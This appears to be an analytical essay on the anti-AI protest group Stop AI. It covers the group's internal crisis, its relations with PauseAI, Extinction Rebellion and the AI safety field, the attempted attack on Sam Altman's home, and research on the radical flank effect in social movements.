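The safeguards worked less well before Friday. The first call to the police achieved nothing, and the group didn't warn the companies until Kirchner was missing, nearly five days after the assault. Expelling him protected Hall and the group's reputation, but it also cut Kirchner off further from the people most likely to notice if he got worse. The daily check-ins were a sensible way to reduce that risk, but they failed.

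### Did the demand for "never" play a part?

There is some evidence that it did. In a 2024 press release quoted by WIRED, Kirchner said he would find "life not worth living" if AI replaced people in making scientific discoveries and doing their jobs, so even perfectly safe AGI would have been a catastrophe for him. Demanding a permanent ban also leaves little room for partial victories. A group that wants better safety tests makes progress when one company adopts them, but Stop AI could protest for years without winning anything it would count as progress.

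But Kirchner had supported a permanent ban on AGI since at least February 2024, 21 months before the alleged assault. His friends described a man who thought his sister would soon die, not one in despair about what AGI would do to human purpose in the next century. Someone who wanted only a five-year pause would have had just as much reason to panic if they thought their sister would soon die.

Ellen thinks AGI would almost certainly cause extinction in the long run, but he never accepted that it was a year away. People who share his view have a reason to oppose AGI for the rest of their lives without treating next month as the last chance. In November he asked activists to drop the deadline but keep demanding a permanent ban.

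Certainty of imminent death probably contributed much more to Kirchner's crisis than the demand for a permanent ban. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Kaufmyn shared Kirchner's timetable and responded by going to jail peacefully. The group also seems to have separated that certainty from the demand. It softened its tone after Kirchner disappeared, but in January 2026 Stop AI (2026) was still calling on social media for "a permanent global ban" on superintelligence.

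### What the group changed

Stop AI spent the winter regrouping. It cancelled a protest at OpenAI's headquarters that Morgan had planned to attend. At the City Hall vigil, members prayed for AI companies' employees "even though we deeply disagree" with their choices. Some of those employees had been hiding their badges not long before the vigil because of a Stop AI founder.

Stop AI's message became less absolute. The old banner said that AI *will* kill everyone, while the group's January post said that superintelligence *could* end all human life. Kaufmyn told Morgan that members wanted to be honest about the stakes but didn't want the message "to be all doom". Hall wanted to persuade people that a different future was still possible. The new message should be easier to live with than a claim that AI will kill everyone by a particular year, and it is more accurate, since nobody knows that.

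The move from a single leader to a leadership council makes it harder for one person to control the money or the message. But it would not obviously have helped Kirchner, because his crisis came after he had lost power.

The mentoring by members of Extinction Rebellion comes closer to addressing the problem. That movement practises what it calls "regenerative culture", building healthy relationships through mutual care so that activists can cope with a frightening cause. But this depends on people accepting help. Kaufmyn said she had wanted to help Kirchner, "but he was always very guarded".

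## How does Stop AI get on with other campaigns?

Stop AI gets on better with people who share its methods than with many who share its fear of AGI. Members of Extinction Rebellion mentor it, while PauseAI refuses to work with it. Lawbreaking and insults explain most of the bad relations. The demand for a permanent ban has kept fewer people away than one might expect, and some of Stop AI's allies have campaigned for a pause rather than a permanent ban.

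### PauseAI

PauseAI US, Holly Elmore's organisation, says it has never worked with Stop AI. In a November 2025 statement disowning the group, posted online with WIRED's report, it attributed the split to the founders' plans for illegal action. PauseAI US has its volunteers sign an agreement to be nonviolent and obey the law, and it also forbids figurative language that someone could take as a threat. Guido Reichstadter would have broken these rules both by chaining a door and by making his remark about bullets.

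The statement contains no objection to a permanent ban. That proves little by itself, because PauseAI US was responding to a reported threat of violence and had good reason to talk about conduct. Its protest alongside Sam Kirchner in February 2024 is better evidence, because he was already saying that nobody should build AGI. Kirchner was also polite about PauseAI's goal, saying in a press release that year that PauseAI might look radical to "AI people and techies" but not to the general public.

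The international organisation PauseAI disagrees with Stop AI about making a ban permanent. PauseAI (2026) says in its charter, "We are not asking for AI development to stop permanently." It wants a pause until binding international safety standards are in place.

But PauseAI chooses its allies mainly by their conduct. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and PauseAI chief executive Fournes rule out allies who they expect will "foster violence" or whose tactics would undermine PauseAI's long-term aims. They say one way the movement could fail is if "violent or illegal factions" attach themselves to it. They think PauseAI could recover if it publicly cut ties quickly, but that the damage would otherwise be catastrophic.

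They also think a movement needs rebels. They borrow a theory from Bill Moyer, an American activist, who held that successful movements fill four roles:

- **Citizens** make concern about the problem seem normal.
- **Reformers** work inside institutions, as ControlAI does when it briefs lawmakers.
- **Change agents** organise the public, which is PauseAI's job.
- **Rebels** force the problem onto the public agenda through defiance.

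Stop AI fits the last role well, so PauseAI's leaders believe somebody should probably do something like what Stop AI does. But they don't want the public to confuse the two groups.

Campaigns can also stop cooperating over tone. Later in 2026, PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leaders because it objected to attacks on people's character, even though those leaders also want a pause and obey the law. Stop AI would have fallen far short of the same standard.

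### The AI safety field

Much of the AI safety field developed around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Some people in the movement work for or advise AI companies, and Stop AI has treated them as enemies.

In February 2025, the month of the blockade, a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at the Effective Altruism Global conference during a talk by Neil Buddy Shah. Shah ran a health charity and chaired Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. According to Transformer, the protester called Shah a "murderer" and then insulted the audience. That April, a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio. Transformer lists this among Stop AI's clashes with the field but doesn't say that the protester belonged to the group.

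Stop AI was also harsh online. It criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, although he has campaigned against AGI for years. It swore at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It also called Oliver Habryka, who runs the company behind the forum LessWrong, a "pro-extinction murderer", according to Techdirt.

Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban explains some of this hostility. Someone who wants a pause until AGI is safe should hope that safety researchers succeed. But someone who thinks nobody can ever control AGI will see a safety researcher at Anthropic as just helping to build something deadly and making it look respectable, which made Shah an obvious target.

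It doesn't explain the attacks on Yudkowsky, who doesn't work for an AI company and co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A group can also dislike the field without demanding a permanent ban. ControlAI devotes more than 500 words of its plan to criticising Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, and Transformer notes that Elmore has also become increasingly critical.

Money may have affected how openly each group could express its dislike. Stop AI was run by volunteers and had no large donors, so it had little to lose by insulting people. Da Rui and Fournes wrote their essay partly to ask the AI safety community for donations, because PauseAI had only enough money to last until October 2026.

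Stop AI's hostility won it one prominent supporter, Émile Torres, a philosopher who has called effective altruism "sort of a cult". Torres appeared on the first episode of the group's podcast and posted a photo in a Stop AI T-shirt. Earlier in 2025, Torres had warned that people in the AI safety community might start talking about targeted killings to prevent AGI, and mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing. That November, a founder of Stop AI itself reportedly gave up on nonviolence, and both Torres and the group denounced him.

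Relations seem to have improved since then. In March 2026, Stop AI took part in a protest whose speakers included Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky. Both founders had lost their places in the group by then, which may have helped. But nobody has said publicly who wrote the insults, so it would be unfair to attribute the change simply to the founders' departure.

### Krueger and Extinction Rebellion

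David Krueger's nonprofit, Evitable, aims to inform and organise the public about large-scale risks from AI. Krueger spoke at Wynd Kaufmyn's press conference on the day her trial opened and urged people to take nonviolent direct action immediately. He said the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads", according to Gazetteer SF.

Krueger also helped to organise the March protest, Stop the AI Race, which drew about 200 people. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* called it the largest AI safety protest in American history. The organisers demanded far less than Stop AI does. They wanted AI companies to commit to a pause that would begin only if their competitors paused too. Stop AI still joined in, so it doesn't insist that its partners want a permanent ban.

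Stuart Russell has helped both sides of the split. He gave the main speech at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026 and testified for Kaufmyn that summer.

Extinction Rebellion was a natural ally because it already believed in civil disobedience, and some of its members had taken up AI as a cause. In the summer of 2025, two of them sprayed chalk slogans such as "Meta Makes Kings" on the windows of Meta's New York offices, Morgan reports. Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, announced the launch of a British group, Pull the Plug, in early 2026, and Reichstadter shared the announcement. Pull the Plug wants ordinary people to have a say in how others use AI in their lives, so its demand, unlike Stop AI's, would allow AGI if the public voted for it.

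PauseAI also worked with Pull the Plug. The two groups organised a march in London on 28 February 2026, where PauseAI counted 300 people. One of the best-known advocates of civil disobedience promotes Pull the Plug, and PauseAI was still willing to cooperate with it on a peaceful march, so PauseAI presumably has no objection to radicals as such.

| Who | What they want | Methods | Relations with Stop AI |
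|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A pause until there are binding safety standards | Lawful protests | Won't ally with groups whose tactics could harm its cause |
| PauseAI US | A pause until AGI is safe | Lawful protests | Refuses to cooperate |
| ControlAI | A law against creating superintelligence, with no end date | Lobbying | No known joint work |
| Stop the AI Race | A pause if all the major companies agree | Marches | Stop AI joined its March 2026 protest |
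| Krueger | A "broad anti-AI coalition" | Marches; urges nonviolent direct action | Spoke at Stop AI's press conference |
| Extinction Rebellion | Action on climate change | Mass civil disobedience | Some members mentor Stop AI |

A campaign's methods are a better guide to whether it will work with Stop AI than its position on a permanent ban. Judged on permanence alone, ControlAI would be the obvious partner and the March protest an unlikely one. The barrier is mostly on one side, because Stop AI will join a peaceful march but PauseAI US won't join a group that blockades buildings.

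### Antiwar, immigration and labour activists

Stop AI's links with the wider left are mainly personal. Kaufmyn, a former union organiser, met the founders at a protest for Palestine. When Morgan interviewed her, she was on her way to a demonstration in Oakland against the Trump administration's immigration policy. Such ties can bring in recruits, but they are not alliances between organisations, and no union seems to have endorsed the ban Stop AI wants.

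Union leaders who want to restrain AI have alternatives to Stop AI. In August 2026 some of them joined climate activists and civil rights leaders in launching Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that wants to freeze AI development while Congress writes rules for it. On 20 October it held rallies in 50 American cities and on college campuses, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Only about two dozen people came to the rally at OpenAI in San Francisco, roughly as many as Stop AI draws by itself, but Stop AI has never organised anything in 50 cities.

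### What a broader message gains and costs

Stop AI's broader message makes it easier to work with the left. Someone who protests against deportations may already worry that the government will use AI to track immigrants, even if they have never heard of recursive self-improvement. Talk of extinction can put such people off. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, told Understanding AI that Bernie Sanders's remarks about extinction were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Some of them think AI companies exaggerate the rapid progress that makes other people fear extinction.

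Most of these complaints have remedies well short of a ban, which is a problem for Stop AI. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and won a contract that stops studios from using it to replace them. Writers can still use AI themselves if the company agrees. A writer who is satisfied with that contract doesn't need a permanent ban on AGI, and Stop AI's proposal would take away a tool the contract lets her use.

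Many people who protest against AI companies also like their products. In early March 2026, about three dozen people gathered at OpenAI to oppose its new contract with the Pentagon. Most of those interviewed for Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* used AI regularly, and several were loyal users of Claude. Stop AI wants governments to destroy Claude, so it can join these protesters in opposing a contract much more easily than it can agree with them on which AI to ban. Krueger, who was there, said he hoped to build a "broad anti-AI coalition", but the reporter left wondering whether there was a coalition at all.

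A broad message can also drive people away. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he joined the July march because he admired its narrow demand, and would have stayed at home if the theme had been "AI BAD". Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, went to the London march and complained of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech" mood that he didn't want to support.

PauseAI viewed the same march more favourably. Da Rui and Fournes report that people who had come because of AI's present harms decided for themselves, at an assembly afterwards, that they wanted a pause. This is the organisers' own account, and a pause is a smaller demand than a permanent ban. But it suggests that a broad march can lead people to a specific demand if the organisers have one ready.

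PauseAI has also faced the drift that Stop AI risks. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the essay, estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. His group therefore focuses its message to politicians and journalists on extinction. Stop AI seems to be doing something similar with its demand. Its broader message has probably made the permanent ban less important to the people who join, but at the press conference in June 2026, its members still called for a complete stop to the development of AGI and superintelligence.

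### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, had allegedly also gone to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the place down. Goldman reported that he had been in contact with both PauseAI and Stop AI. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

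PauseAI said he had joined its public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which contained "explicit calls to violence". In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Elmore pointed out that the server belonged to the international organisation and that he had never held any official role. She was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters started asking her about him, and she felt "smeared".

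PauseAI's own response, *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, called such violence "morally wrong", not merely bad for the cause. It said that some frightened people had lost faith in democracy and that PauseAI offered them hope because it believed a pause was achievable. It added, "We are not so-called doomers."

Stop AI said that Moreno-Gama had joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting.

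Both accounts come from groups with reputations to protect, but nothing in them suggests that either group encouraged him. They also show how little a forum's rules can do. Campaigners say every day that it is time to act, so PauseAI had no obvious reason to remove him for saying it. Stop AI's rule kept talk of violence off its forum but didn't reveal why he had asked.

Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said that some members were anxious about being associated with the attack. She thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because it would "give people something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, partly supports her. He told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns about technology can fuel resentment, citing the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened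 to them. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longtime critic of the groups, replied in effect that they create the panic themselves. Both could be right, because a group might give most frightened people a peaceful outlet and still make one of them more frightened.

The scrutiny fell on PauseAI as well as Stop AI, even though PauseAI opposes lawbreaking and wants only a pause. Goldman noted that the two groups have similar names. Elmore expects people to learn to tell them apart as AI becomes a bigger political issue. Until they do, anything that damages Stop AI's reputation could damage PauseAI's too.

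### Do radicals help moderates?

A movement's radical wing can affect support for its moderates, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Radicals might make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they might make the whole movement look dangerous.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied how radical the other group's tactics and agenda were, but always described the moderate group in the same way.

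Study participants supported a moderate group more when another group used radical tactics, such as destroying property or violence. The moderates seemed less radical by contrast, so participants identified with them more. A radical agenda did not have this effect. If the same is true of AI campaigns, a Stop AI blockade might make PauseAI look more reasonable, but demanding that the ban be permanent would do little to help any group.

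Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). In November 2022, Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for four days. Hallam later went to prison for helping to plan it. The researchers surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to about 53%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

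This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would provide, because the researchers couldn't choose who heard about the protests. A United Nations climate summit had also begun that week. Someone who followed news of the summit could have heard more about Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth without one causing the other. But the result agrees with the experiments, and it comes from a real protest that annoyed a lot of drivers.

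Radical groups themselves usually lose support when they use extreme tactics. In all six experiments that Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), people supported movements less if they used tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of the experiments, people also became less supportive of the cause itself. Extreme tactics could help in the 2022 experiments, perhaps because participants there had a moderate group to support instead.

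There seems to be no published experiment on AI protests, so any prediction for Stop AI relies on evidence from these other movements. There are three reasons to expect a smaller effect, or even a harmful one.

**Few people have heard of Stop AI**, whereas most people in Britain knew of Just Stop Oil by the end of 2022. Suppose that one American in 50 has heard of Stop AI, and that it raises support for PauseAI among those people by 3 percentage points, as Just Stop Oil did for Friends of the Earth among the British public. National support for PauseAI would then rise by 0.06 percentage points (3 × 1/50), which is too little for an ordinary poll to detect. The effect might be larger among AI companies' employees, who have to walk past the protests.

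Stop AI's tactics are also milder than those in the 2022 experiments. A sit-in at a closed office is much less shocking than violence, so it should create less contrast with moderate groups. And Stop AI isn't the only group whose protests make other campaigns look moderate. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before being hauled out.

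**People confuse the groups.** Participants in the experiments read clear descriptions of two separate factions, but after the attack on Altman's home, the public learned that the suspect had posted on PauseAI's server. A violent act is unlikely to make moderates look better if people think they had something to do with it. PauseAI US's refusal to work with Stop AI could therefore help the whole movement by making it easier to tell the groups apart.

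Two hunger strikes in September 2025 give a rough idea of what a radical tactic can achieve with different demands. Anthropic never answered Reichstadter's demand that it stop immediately. In London, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet asked Google DeepMind to stop releasing models on the condition that everyone else agreed to stop, and ended their strike after two and a half weeks without an answer. Four months later, when a journalist asked Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company joined it, he replied, "I think so."

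Trazzi counts this as a success, though nobody has shown that the strike caused it, and the answer committed Hassabis to nothing. It was easy for him to give because his company wouldn't have to do anything until its rivals did, whereas Reichstadter's demand would have ended Anthropic's business at once. Trazzi used the same approach for Stop the AI Race, choosing a demand that he thought companies' leaders and employees could support.

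If Stop AI's blockades do have a positive radical flank effect, they should increase support for groups like PauseAI and their demand for a pause, even though Stop AI itself wants a permanent ban.
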